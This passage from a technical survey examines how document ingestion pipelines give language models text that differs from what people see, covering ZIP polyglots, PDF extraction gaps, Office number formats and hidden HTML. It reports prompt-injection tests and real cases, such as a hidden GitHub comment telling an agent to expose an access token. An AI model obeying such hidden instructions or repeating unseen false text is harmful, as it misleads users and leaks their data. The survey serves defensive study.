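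CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a warning on 9 March and withdrew it on 24 March. Its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines..."* (2026) explains that staff had thought the unzip tools in Windows and Linux could open these files, but further tests showed that they couldn't. Common tools such as 7-Zip and Python's ZIP module try to extract the files and stop with an error. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the identifier as rejected.

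An attacker would need a special program on the victim's computer to recover the hidden content. TechSpot reports that malware analysts had already raised this objection, comparing the file to a corrupt or password-protected archive, which a scanner can't read either. They are right, because the attacker has to get the program onto the computer by some other route, and a program that can unpack a damaged archive could just as well decrypt an encrypted one.

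Cisco confirmed that ClamAV, its open-source virus scanner, cannot scan such files. It doesn't regard this as a vulnerability but will consider a change in a future release.

For an ingestion pipeline, Zombie ZIP is much less worrying than the uv flaw, because an extractor built on a standard ZIP library would report an error instead of returning hidden text. Coding agents might be an exception, because an agent that gets an error may write its own script to recover the contents, and that script could extract the hidden text just as the attacker's special program would. This is speculation, but developers could reasonably tell agents to leave damaged archives alone.

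### Files that are valid in two formats

A ZIP parser that starts at the end of a file doesn't need the file to begin with an archive. A self-extracting archive can therefore have a program at the front and a ZIP archive after it, so the file is valid as both. Researchers call a file that is valid in two or more formats a polyglot.

In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched public reports on cyberattacks for polyglots. They found 15 attacks that used them and collected 30 samples. One group of attackers was distributing IcedID, which steals banking details, and another had links to the North Korean group Lazarus. The attackers most often hid scripts or archives behind an image so that security tools would treat the file as a picture.

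Polyglots can also deceive people about a document's content. Koch and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration by Popescu, in which a file was both a PDF and a TIFF image. The victim opens the file as a PDF authorising a bank transfer and signs it digitally. The attacker then changes only the file extension, so the bank's computer displays the image, which gives a much larger amount. The signature is still valid because the file's contents have not changed. Nobody has published this attack against a document agent, but some frameworks, including LlamaIndex, choose a parser by the file extension.

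Existing detection tools have trouble with these files. Koch and colleagues tested five of them on polyglots modelled on real attacks, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real cases found. The best existing tool scored 93.32% at recognising polyglots, and the best at naming all of a file's formats scored 83.74%. The researchers' own detector scored 99.20% and 99.47% respectively.

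These scores are less informative than they look because about 96% of the test files were polyglots, while nearly every file in ordinary mail has a single format. If the researchers calculated F1 in the usual way, a tool that labelled every file a polyglot would have scored about 98% on the simpler task, better than any of the existing tools. The more useful result is that those tools seldom raised false alarms but missed many polyglots. A test on ordinary mail would be needed to find out whether they can catch polyglots there without constant false alarms.

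In an earlier experiment by Bridges and colleagues, which Koch and colleagues summarise, four leading commercial security products detected none of 199 files that were both a JPEG image and a malicious Java program. The products probably identified the image and never examined the Java part, although Koch and colleagues say they cannot prove this.

Extraction pipelines may stop early in the same way. The *file* program uses the libmagic library, as unstructured does. It was very good at identifying the first format in a polyglot but much worse at finding the second. A pipeline that relies on it would probably choose one parser and ignore the rest of the file. This is dangerous when another program in the chain, or the person checking the document, opens it in the other format. Koch and colleagues did not test modern Office files, so the risk for those files is even less certain.

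### Errors in format detection

Format detectors also make mistakes on files that nobody has tampered with. *Formats over Time* (2012) compared Apache Tika with DROID, a tool used by archivists, on files from the UK web. The two tools produced 174 conflicting combinations of file type. In the largest conflict the paper describes, Tika identified almost three million files as JPEG images, while DROID identified them as PICT, an old image format. DROID's test for PICT checked a single byte, which many unrelated files matched. Both tools have changed since then.

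Google's Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, is more accurate than older tools. *Magika* (2024) reports an average F1 score of 99% on 1.2 million test files, with the largest gains on text formats such as source code. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) tested 54 types of text file and reports a score of 0.91 for Magika and 0.98 for a new tool, Labeler. Each tool did best in the paper that introduced it, so the ranking is uncertain. The variation suggests that a detector's published accuracy may not hold for the documents a particular company receives.

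High accuracy on ordinary files is also little evidence of accuracy on hostile ones. Gmail uses Magika, alongside other detectors, to send each attachment to a malware scanner for its file type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) made Magika misidentify malicious files in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. With Google's permission, they also got malware through Gmail's entire detection system. They could plan the exact changes because Google had published the model that Gmail was using.

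The researchers then developed a defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. It makes the attack much harder but does not rule it out. Against the new version, an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

The Gmail result is strong evidence that a sender can steer format detection, but the detector there chose between malware scanners. Nasr and colleagues did not test what happens in an ingestion pipeline, where the detector would choose between extractors and a wrong choice might produce an error, garbled text or no text at all.

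## How can a PDF give the model text that is not on the page?

The text a person sees in a PDF can differ from the text an extractor produces, even when the file is undamaged and every parser reads its structure the same way. Adobe developed the format in the 1990s so that a page would look the same on any computer or printer.

### Why PDF separates drawing from text

*Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)* (Allison, 2022) illustrates the separation between displayed and extracted text with a file that contains only the words "Hello World!", typed in Word and saved as a PDF. The drawing instructions store the H as the code for an exclamation mark. The file's font draws an H for that code, so the page looks right, and a program that only displays the page needs nothing more. Text extractors look up the code in the font's character table, which lists it as H.

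Search and accessibility depend on this table and on similar features. *Extraction of Text Content*, a clause of the PDF standard, lets the table list several letters for a single shape, so a search for "offline" still works when a font draws "ff" or "ffl" as one joined shape. The clause also lets authors supply replacement text for a whole passage. *Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, a W3C guide to making documents accessible, describes tagged PDF, which adds information about a document's structure so that other programs can extract the text or refit it to a different page size.

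These features are useful because the declared text can differ from the shapes. A rule requiring them to match would also be hard to enforce. A Latin A and a Greek capital alpha usually look the same, and a program would have to recognise every shape in every font, including symbols drawn for a single document.

Many files also lack the character table, which is optional in most PDFs because programs can display a page without it. If none of the standard's methods identifies a character, an extractor may choose one itself, so two extractors can both follow the standard and return different text.

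A PDF's extracted text can also differ from the visible page when no attacker is involved. Allison found a 2002 conference paper that looks normal on screen but turns into gibberish when its text is copied from Adobe's reader or extracted with a widely used tool. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* also reports errors in a PDF's text layer.

PDF/A, a version of the format for archives, only partly solves the problem. Its basic level, "b", guarantees only that a document will keep its appearance, while a stricter level, "u", requires every font to have a correct character table (Hendall, 2026, *Why PDF/A's conformance level "b" fails machine reading*). Hendall recommends the stricter level for archives that models will read. It should prevent many accidental errors, but a hostile file can contain a complete table with false entries.

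### Four kinds of difference

Liu and Ming identified 25 extraction gaps, meaning ways to make the extracted text differ from the page, and sorted them into four families.

| Family | Number of gaps | What a person sees | What an extractor may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding text | 3 | the drawn text | different text that the file declares in its place |
| Hidden text | 11 | the page without the extra text | the page's text plus the extra text |
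| Reading order | 3 | words in their proper places | the same words in another order |
| Font decoding | 8 | normal text | the right text, wrong characters or nothing, depending on the extractor |

An attacker can override the text on a page by misusing the PDF features that help with joined letters and screen readers. A contract might show a payment term of 30 days but give "90 days" as the replacement text for that passage. An extractor that uses the replacement text returns 90 days, although nothing on the page is invisible. Extractors that don't support replacement text are immune to two of the three gaps in this family, as Liu and Ming found with the desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio. But these programs also ignore replacement text that an honest author added for blind readers.

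Hidden text is the best-known example. Allison lists several common ways it arises, by accident or on purpose: the text may be off the page, too small to read, the same colour as the background, or behind an image. Some scanners also use hidden text legitimately, running OCR and placing the recognised text invisibly over the picture of each page so that people can select and search it. An extractor that dropped all invisible text would return nothing for these documents. But if it keeps the text, the output usually doesn't show that the text was invisible, because plain text has no positions or colours. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that a safety check on the extracted text can then examine only the wording.

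The reading-order gaps arise because a PDF can store its text in any order and still draw each piece in the right place. The PDF Association's *What you may be missing when you search PDF documents* shows two PDFs that look identical. Most search tools find the phrase "final check" in one but miss it in the other, which stores the words in a different order. Extractors often try to infer the right order from positions on the page, but they can get columns and tables wrong. An attacker could use this in a price list to make the extracted text pair a price with the wrong product, even though every word and number is visible on the page.

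In the font-decoding gaps, the file lacks some of the information that links its font to characters. Programs still draw the page correctly, but each extractor guesses the text by its own rules. An attacker therefore has less control here than with overriding text. Hendall considers plausible but wrong text the most dangerous result, because no program reports an error.

Only the 11 hidden-text gaps conceal anything on the page. A search for white or tiny text would miss the other 14.

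### Earlier attacks

Researchers exploited this separation before language models became common. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) made PDFs whose extracted text differed from the text shown on the page. With these PDFs, they could influence which reviewers a conference's software assigned to a paper, get a low score from the plagiarism checker Turnitin, and have Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo index documents under unrelated keywords.

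Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, applied the idea to language models by using altered fonts to hide instructions from human readers in web pages and documents. Some of these instructions got models to pass on unwanted content or leak a user's data through a connected tool. Success rates varied with the wording and the sensitivity of the data. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested altered fonts on six platforms and misled most of those that relied on extracted text. Liu and Ming found no exact precedent in earlier attacks of this kind for 14 of their 25 gaps.

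### How 16 PDF tools handled the gaps

Liu and Ming had a language model search the Arlington tables of PDF's rules for places that leave room for interpretation. From these they generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF programs. At least two programs gave different results for 154 groups, and for 72 of those they extracted different text. Many of the 72 had the same cause, so the researchers merged those and kept the cases that they could reproduce reliably and trace to a single mechanism.

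They then made a one-page PDF for each gap, gave each file a unique marker, and ran all 25 files through 16 tools. Ten of the tools both draw pages and extract text. These include the commercial readers Adobe Acrobat, Foxit and PDF Expert, and PDFium, the library in Google's Chrome browser. The other six, including pypdf and the commercial service LlamaParse, supply text to other software. They counted a gap as exposed when a tool returned the marker or another expected error that was not on the page.

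| Gaps exposed, out of 25 | Tools that draw and extract | Tools tested on extraction only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 22 | PDFium (22) | pypdf (20) |
| 15 to 19 | MuPDF (19), PDF Expert (19), PDFBox (18), Poppler (17), Foxit (16), PDF.js (15) | Docling (18), pdfminer (17), Unstructured (17) |
| 9 to 12 | Xpdf (12), Ghostscript (11), Adobe Acrobat (9) | OpenDataLoader (11), LlamaParse (10) |

For the ten tools that draw pages, the researchers compared the text each tool extracted with the picture it drew of the same page, and inspected every picture by eye. The mismatches therefore arose within a single program, unlike the disagreements between ZIP parsers. Using the same PDF library to display a document and extract its text would not have prevented them.

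The extractors that AI developers commonly use did no better than the rest: pypdf, pdfminer and Tika's PDFBox each exposed at least 17 gaps.

Adobe Acrobat had the lowest count, but it did not extract all of the other 16 files correctly. It failed to export any text from several font-decoding files, and Liu and Ming recorded these as failures rather than exposed gaps. For a pipeline, a failure is usually better than false text because somebody may notice the failure.

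The counts also weight every gap equally, whether it lets an attacker write a whole paragraph or garbles four characters, and an attacker needs only one gap that works. The difference between 9 and 22 is therefore a better guide to how closely a tool follows the page than to how safe it is.

### When the wrong text reaches a model

The false text does harm only if a model uses it. In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested whether models would do so on seven commercial services, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They sent PDFs through each vendor's official API with ordinary requests that did not tell the model to ignore the page.

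The documents were more realistic this time. In some tests the model had to summarise a short news story, and the attack succeeded if the summary repeated a claim that was not on the page. In others the model had to answer a question with a few words from the document, and the attack succeeded if it gave the false answer. The researchers ran both kinds of test on eleven gaps, which made 36 combinations. They read every summary that counted as a successful attack and excluded those in which the model only warned about hidden text.

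Each service exposed between 12 and 21 of the 25 gaps. A gap counted as exposed if the attack succeeded in at least one of ten calls, but attacks usually worked nearly every time or not at all. In the summary tests, the attack worked at least once in 69 pairings of a gap with a service, and in 65 of those it worked at least eight times in ten. In the question tests, 96 of 100 such pairings reached that rate.

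Ten calls are too few to measure success rates precisely. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 72%. This matters little for the main result, since an attack that works 72% of the time is still usable.

The researchers also ran the same documents without the gaps, with the same visible story and request. In 1,260 such control runs, no model produced the false claim or answer, so the models were not making the claims up when the gaps were present.

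The models usually had the information they needed to detect the false text. OpenAI's *File inputs*, Google's *Document understanding* and Anthropic's *PDF support* all describe sending the model both the extracted text and an image of each page. If the services worked this way in March, as seems likely, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.6 received a correct image of the page and still repeated the false text. Supplying both versions is evidently not enough to make a model compare them.

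### The same model with different ingestion software

Liu and Ming conclude that exposure depends mainly on the ingestion software and not on the model's name alone. They repeated the tests in the vendors' web chats, with these results:

| Model | Gaps exposed through the API | Gaps exposed in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
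| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (a different model in each) | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

The web tests were manual, so differences of one or two gaps may not mean much, but the result for Gemini is much harder to dismiss. Its web chat exposed no gaps on one-page files, probably because it read the page as an image. When the researchers put the same attack at the end of a 120-page document, the same model on the same website exposed 21 gaps.

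A PDF can also reach a model through a cloud company that hosts other vendors' models. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI and 17 through Microsoft's Azure, while Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 through both Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. An earlier version of Anthropic's *PDF support* says that one of Bedrock's interfaces gave Claude only the extracted text unless the developer enabled citations. A developer who turned citations off would therefore also have removed the page images, perhaps without realising it.

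Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 share ingestion software, and they exposed the same 15 gaps even though Opus is much more capable than Haiku. This is the best evidence for the role of the ingestion software. If the models had been catching discrepancies themselves, Opus would probably have caught more.

Tests from outside can't fully show whether an attack failed because the extractor dropped the false text or because the model preferred the page image, though, since the answer looks the same in both cases. Web chats also give the model the vendor's own instructions, which could affect what it does with a document. In their tests of desktop programs, Liu and Ming avoided this ambiguity by checking the text that reached the local model instead of its answer. False text got through for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio, so running a model on your own computer doesn't remove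 the problem.

Extractors differ consistently enough to be identified by their output. A four-page test PDF gave a different result for each of the 16 tools. A company could periodically send such a file to its provider to check whether the extraction has changed, and an attacker could use one to learn which gaps are worth trying. For commercial services, the result identifies only a type of behaviour, not the exact program. The Kimi web chat, for example, displayed a record of using a particular PDF library, but its answer did not match that library's output.

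### Longer documents and newer services

Liu and Ming wrote one-page documents for all the main tests. They also added 14 of the gaps to an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked. At least one of the six text extractors returned the marker for every gap, so the gaps don't depend on specially simple files. Liu and Ming did not run this PDF through the commercial services, so it is less clear how often a model would repeat a false sentence in a long contract. In a retrieval system, the passage would also have to match the user's question well enough to reach the model.

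The researchers kept these 25 gaps because they caused differences, so a score of 12 out of 25 doesn't mean that half of all PDFs, or half of all possible attacks, would mislead a service. They don't claim the list is complete, and a service that handled all 25 could still be open to others.

The services have also changed since March. GPT-5.5 exposed 18 gaps, three fewer than GPT-5.4. The three that closed involved text hidden by unusual position or size, while the overriding-text and font-decoding gaps remained. OpenAI's documentation now uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples. It still describes sending extracted text alongside page images, but models from GPT-5.6 onward receive sharper images by default, which may help them detect differences between the two. The March results can't show whether it does, and they shouldn't be read as a ranking of current services.

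Liu and Ming told all seven vendors about their findings before submitting the paper, and were still working with the vendors when they revised it in October 2026. Liu and Ming report no fixes apart from the three gaps that GPT-5.5 no longer exposed.

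## How do Office files and web pages give the model something other than what people see?

Office files store most of their text as ordinary characters, so an extractor rarely has to guess which letter a shape stands for, as it may with a PDF. The extractor's output can still differ from what Word, Excel or PowerPoint displays, because those applications apply many rules before drawing a file on the screen. Li groups the differences by three decisions an extractor's developers must make: what to include, how to interpret values and in what order to output the text.

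### A budget of $1,000 or $1,000,000

In Li's main example, the cell for the total in a budget spreadsheet stores 1,000,000, but its number format makes Excel show the figure in thousands, as $1,000. The extractor markitdown ignores the format and returns 1,000,000. A manager who opens the file in Excel may approve a budget of $1,000, while an assistant that summarises the same file reports a million.

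A spreadsheet cell can display one value and store another without any hidden text in the file. A check that compares the extractor's output with the cell's stored content finds a perfect match. Li ran a cell like this through seven spreadsheet extractors, and six returned the stored number, while only Apache Tika returned the displayed value of $1,000.

Accountants have legitimate uses for this format, which makes it harder to decide what an extractor should return. If the column heading says "thousands of dollars", the displayed $1,000 means a million dollars, which matches the stored value of 1,000,000. But a model that reads 1,000,000 under the same heading might take it for a billion. To get the amount right, a model needs the stored value, the format and the heading, and most extractors leave out the format.

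### Text that extractors add or leave out

Li studied ten popular extractors, among them markitdown, Docling, unstructured, Tika and openpyxl, to find out what they include. A program analysed the source code of the underlying libraries to find which elements of an Office file they can read. Li then planted a unique string in each place that can hold text, ran the extractors and searched their output for the strings.

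In 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what people see. In 19 of these, an extractor included text that people don't see, and in the other 12 it dropped text that they do.

| Format | Places with added text | Places with dropped text | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 | adds speaker notes, hidden slides and image descriptions |
| Word | 4 | 8 | drops headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes |
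| Excel | 5 | 3 | adds hidden sheets and rows; drops sheet names and chart text |

In PowerPoint files, markitdown returned text from nine places people don't see, the most of any tool. The tools that dropped the most visible text were python-docx and unstructured, which each missed six places in Word files.

Not all of these differences are mistakes. Li treats the slide show as the human view of a PowerPoint file, so speaker notes count as unseen even though the presenter reads them. Many people who ask for a summary of a presentation would want the notes included. But the output given to the model may not mark which text came from the notes and which from the slide.

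Some extractors also returned text out of reading order. On a slide with four text boxes in two rows, only Docling returned the boxes in the order a person would read them. The other four PowerPoint extractors used either the order of the boxes in the file or their exact coordinates, neither of which has to match reading order. In Word files, all six extractors joined a word that the file stores in two pieces. This is usually correct, but if one piece is hidden, the extractor can produce a word that appears nowhere on the page.

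### Starting from the specification

For *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues had a language model read the Office specification in 23 portions and flag any feature that might make Office display one thing and an extractor output another. (Two of the paper's five authors, Liu and Ming, also did the PDF study.) The model flagged 639 candidates. A model then wrote a program to build a test file for each candidate, and 542 of the programs worked. Microsoft Office displayed the true text and not the false text in 412 of the files, and at least one of 13 extraction tools returned the false text for 163 of those. After removing duplicates and cases outside their scope, the researchers had 21 distinct mechanisms.

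One of the 21 involves formulas. A spreadsheet stores each formula with its last calculated result. In Liu and colleagues' example, Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file and displays 57,299. An extractor that can't calculate formulas returns the stored result, which the attacker has changed to 92,874.

PowerPoint accounts for 10 of the 19 places where Li found added text, but for only one of the 21 mechanisms in Liu and colleagues' list, which has 12 for Excel and eight for Word. Much of the difference comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues count what people see in the ordinary editing window, not in the slide show, and they exclude speaker notes. They also exclude white or tiny text, because Office still draws it.

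A more important difference is that Liu and colleagues counted only false text that reaches the output, not visible text that an extractor drops. By that measure, python-docx was among the safest Word tools, returning false text for one of the eight mechanisms. In Li's test it also returned little unseen text, but it was among the worst for dropping footers and other visible text. It seems to avoid false text mainly by reading less of the file. The broad converters had the opposite problem, with markitdown returning false text for 17 of the 21 mechanisms and Tika for 16. Tika did well on the budget example, but it returned the stored value for both number formats that Liu and colleagues tested.

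### How common these features are in ordinary files

A security tool might detect hostile Office files by looking for unusual structure. Li measured how common the relevant features are in 2,229 real files from a research collection and national open-data portals. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of the presentations and footers in 56% of the Word documents. Hidden text appeared in 7% of the Word documents, and 7% of the spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a value.

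A detector that flagged all these features would therefore flag most presentations and most Word documents. A footer that an attacker uses to hide a safety limit from the model has the same structure as a footer with a page number. Li concludes that a detector has to compare what the model receives with what a person sees, and proposes a defence called Prism that does this.

Liu and colleagues are a little more hopeful about examining file structure. In 4,263 ordinary files, 16 of their 21 mechanisms appeared in fewer than 2% of files in the relevant format, including six that didn't appear at all. A company could reasonably have someone check files with such rare features. The other five mechanisms, which include hidden columns and image descriptions, were too common for manual review.

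Rates for some of the same features differ between the studies. Hidden sheets appeared in 6% of Li's spreadsheets but in fewer than 2% of Liu and colleagues', with a similar gap for hidden text in Word files. The files came from different collections, so a company would have to count the features in its own documents before relying on either set of figures. An attacker who knew about the detector could also choose one of the common features.

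### What assistants and agents did with the files

Li built five kinds of misleading document and tried them on four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026:

- a compliance report with hidden text that claims a security certification
- a pump manual that gives the maximum pressure, 80 psi, only in the footer
- a spreadsheet with a total like the one in the budget example
- a slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", which many extractors return with the two parties swapped
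- an audit report in which a hidden prefix turns "authorized" into "unauthorized"

Each system had ten trials with each kind. An attack succeeded if the response adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

| System | All trials | Number format | Slide order | Hidden claim | Changed word | Missing footer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (chat) | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
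| Microsoft 365 Copilot (chat) | 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude (chat) | 80% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| ChatGPT (chat) | 40% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (coding) | 86% | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Codex (coding) | 82% | 9 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code (coding) | 24% | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity (coding) | 22% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. Antigravity and Claude Code resisted best, but each failed all ten trials with one kind of document. Removing hidden text is evidently not enough, since ChatGPT never repeated the hidden claim or the changed word but gave the wrong number and the wrong order every time.

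The pattern of tens and zeros matters more than the exact percentages. Li used only a few documents for each attack, so ten trials mostly show whether a system repeats a mistake. The two groups also had different tasks. The chat assistants got the prompt "Summarize this file", while the coding agents got a specific request, such as finding the total on an invoice. A summary can leave out a footer just to be brief, so the missing-footer result is clearer for the coding agents, which had to summarise the manual's operating limits.

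Claude Code and Antigravity did much better than Copilot CLI and Codex because they inspected the file more thoroughly, looking through the parts of the archive. Antigravity did about as well as Claude Code while using a smaller model. Even for these two agents, each result depended on whether they took one particular step. Antigravity usually checked the number format, so it could tell the user that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. It didn't read the manual's footer, so it missed the pressure limit in all ten trials. Claude Code found the pressure limit but never applied the number format.

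### Is it the model or the software around it?

Li ran a controlled experiment to check that the extracted text caused the wrong answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 each received the same question with markitdown's output for either a misleading document or a clean version, and nothing else changed. The experiment covered four of the five attacks, leaving out slide order, which depends heavily on the choice of extractor. All three models gave the false answer in all ten trials with the misleading text and the right answer in all ten with the clean text. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had ignored the format for those as well, so they added up to the inflated total and the model accepted it.

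This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the prompt restricted the models to the extracted text, and a model that never receives the footer can't report the pressure limit. The experiment shows that false text alone is enough to produce a false answer, even from a strong model, but not how much of the difference between, say, ChatGPT and Gemini comes from their extractors.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on that question, using many more documents. They took passages from real financial reports and made ten documents for each of the 21 mechanisms, each containing a false fact. They submitted all 210 documents ten times to each of four APIs: GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and Qwen-doc-turbo. The models returned the false fact in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the API. In seven web chatbots, the range was 52% to 76%. When the researchers removed the false facts and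 submitted the files to the APIs again, no model produced a false fact in 840 trials.

For each chatbot and mechanism, either all ten documents worked or none did. This pattern is more likely if fixed software returned the false fact or left it out than if the models sometimes noticed the discrepancy. Three Claude models of different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, used the same document software and exposed the same 16 mechanisms. GLM 5.2 exposed five more mechanisms in its web chat than through its API.

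The extracted text can also depend on the library version. Pandoc 3.8.3 ignored a text box placed outside the page, while version 3.10 returned its text. A developer who installs a routine update may therefore change the model's input without changing the model or the prompt.

Li also concludes that the ingestion path matters more than the model, but the choice of model partly determines the path when the model can decide how to read a file. This happened in one of the paper's tests, which used Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model behind its assistant. All five attacks succeeded every time with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none succeeded with Grok-4.6-xhigh. All the models began with extracted text, but Grok also had a vision model look at the displayed document.

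These weaknesses are likely to be widespread. Liu and colleagues found that 16 popular open-source projects for building AI applications relied on a small set of extractors. Four of the projects, including Microsoft's AutoGen, used markitdown. The researchers told several vendors about their results, but neither study reports a fix. As with the PDF gaps, the files are valid and there is often no single bug to repair.

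### Hidden text in web pages

Web pages can hide text in even more ways. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, describes style rules that hide text in much the same ways as a PDF can. HTML can also contain text that a browser doesn't normally display, such as developers' comments, descriptions for search engines and labels for screen readers. An extractor that ignores the style rules may return any of this hidden text.

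Studies of web pages have mostly tested hidden instructions, so their results depend on both whether the model receives the text and whether it obeys it. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built 6,200 social-media-style pages and fed them to retrieval systems. The prompt told the models not to follow any instructions in the pages.

| Where the instruction was | Followed, raw page | Followed after removing hidden elements |
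|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage | 34% | 12% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30% | 10% |
| Image description | 28% | 11% |
| Text using zero-width characters | 23% | 23% |
| Screen-reader label | 10% | 9% |

Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen. They sit inside ordinary text, so removing hidden elements leaves them in place. A separate step that strips out these characters reduced that attack's success rate to 8%.

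These rates are weak evidence about current assistants because the models were small or old, such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. About half the pages were variants with visible instructions, and Guo and Wei don't give separate rates for the pages with hidden instructions. The comparison between the two columns is more useful than the rates.

A smaller test, reported in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025), reached a different result on image descriptions. None of its successful attacks used them or screen-reader labels. Verma and Yadav gave two models the full HTML and visible text of 140 pages with added instructions and asked for summaries. The instructions worked in 29% of cases with Llama 4 Scout and 16% with Gemma 9B. In one case, an instruction in a page's description for search engines made the model summarise customer reviews in the voice of a pirate. Because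 the models received the raw HTML, the test shows what can happen when a pipeline does no extraction.

Many coding agents work on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments in bug reports, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for hidden text addressed to AI. They found 2,281 cases, of which 43 were attacks. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project that contained a hidden comment instructing the project's agent to expose an access token.

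Attacks like this are rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, and most models seem to resist them. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, only one, a small, fast model, complied, in 19% of cases. It never complied once the researchers removed the HTML comments. But removing comments everywhere would also delete the messages that projects had left for their own agents, which made up about two thirds of the 2,281 cases.

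### When a sanitiser and a browser disagree

A program that removes unwanted HTML has to parse the page first, and its parser may disagree with the browser's. Websites have had this problem for years with comments and other formatted text from visitors. They pass the HTML through a sanitiser, which parses it into a tree, deletes anything that could run a script and writes the rest back out as text. The browser then parses that text again. If the sanitiser treats a passage as harmless text and the browser treats it as markup, a script can get through.

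Browsers make this more likely because they repair broken HTML rather than reject it, and the repair sometimes moves elements to another part of the page. The result can depend on the browser, its settings and where the website inserts the text, and a sanitiser on a server doesn't have this information. Chrome and Firefox can build different trees from the same HTML, so no single parser can match both.

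Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, tested 11 sanitisers in five programming languages with 12 million pieces of difficult HTML. They got scripts past nine of them, six in their default settings and three only in more permissive ones. In 19,843 cases, the HTML was harmless until a sanitiser rewrote it. Maintainers had fixed most of the flaws by the time the paper came out, but a few were still open, and two of the sanitisers used abandoned code.

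A sanitiser can be secure and still parse HTML inaccurately. Klein and Johns scored how closely each sanitiser's tree matched the browser's, with 1 for a perfect match. The two sanitisers they couldn't bypass scored only about 0.2 and 0.4 against Chrome, while the most accurate scored 0.94 and still let scripts through in its permissive setting. In *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, the slides for a talk on the work, Klein put the average similarity below 60% and noted that even secure sanitisers mangle their input. In an ingestion pipeline, such mangling could keep text that people see on the page from reaching the model.

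Klein and Johns tested scripts in browsers, so we can only infer how their results apply to models. A pipeline that sanitises a page and then extracts its text also parses the page twice, and the two parses can disagree in the same way. Guo and Wei removed hidden elements with DOMPurify, one of the sanitisers that Klein and Johns had bypassed, although developers have since fixed those flaws. The test pages used ordinary hiding methods, so an attacker who designed a page to confuse the sanitiser might do better than the 12% in Guo and Wei's results. Displaying the page in a real browser would show more reliably what people see, but it would also run a stranger's scripts, which puts the host at risk.

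## Can the extracted text be checked against what a person sees?

Liu and Ming define two properties that a check would have to establish. Extracted text is sound if it contains no important claim that the page lacks or contradicts, and complete if it omits no important claim that the page makes. A claim is important if adding, removing or changing it would alter the answer to the user's task. This definition sensibly tolerates harmless differences, such as a missing page number, but it also means that nobody can finish checking a file before knowing what the user will ask. Practical defences use weaker checks, which look for differences of any kind or for features that tend to cause them.

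Hidden text is hard to detect from the extracted text alone. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found text hidden from human readers in about 1% of them. In more than 90% of those cases, the hidden text gave no instructions. It was mostly material like lists of skills, which looks like any other résumé text once extracted. PromptGuard, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, detected only 5% of the affected résumés in a test sample.

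### Filters for hidden text

A hidden-text filter checks properties such as size, colour and position, and drops or flags text that a person couldn't see. OpenDataLoader was the only publicly available extractor in Liu and Ming's study advertised as having built-in filters against prompt injection in PDFs. In its tested configuration, it blocked 3 of the 11 hidden-text gaps. The other eight got through, as did one gap that overrides text and two that change the reading order. A better hidden-text filter might have caught more of the eight, but it wouldn't have caught the override or reading-order gaps because they don't hide anything.

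Kimi's service seems to filter hidden text too. It suppressed most hidden paragraphs in the summary tests but let through most of the attacks in the question tests, where the false text was only a few characters long.

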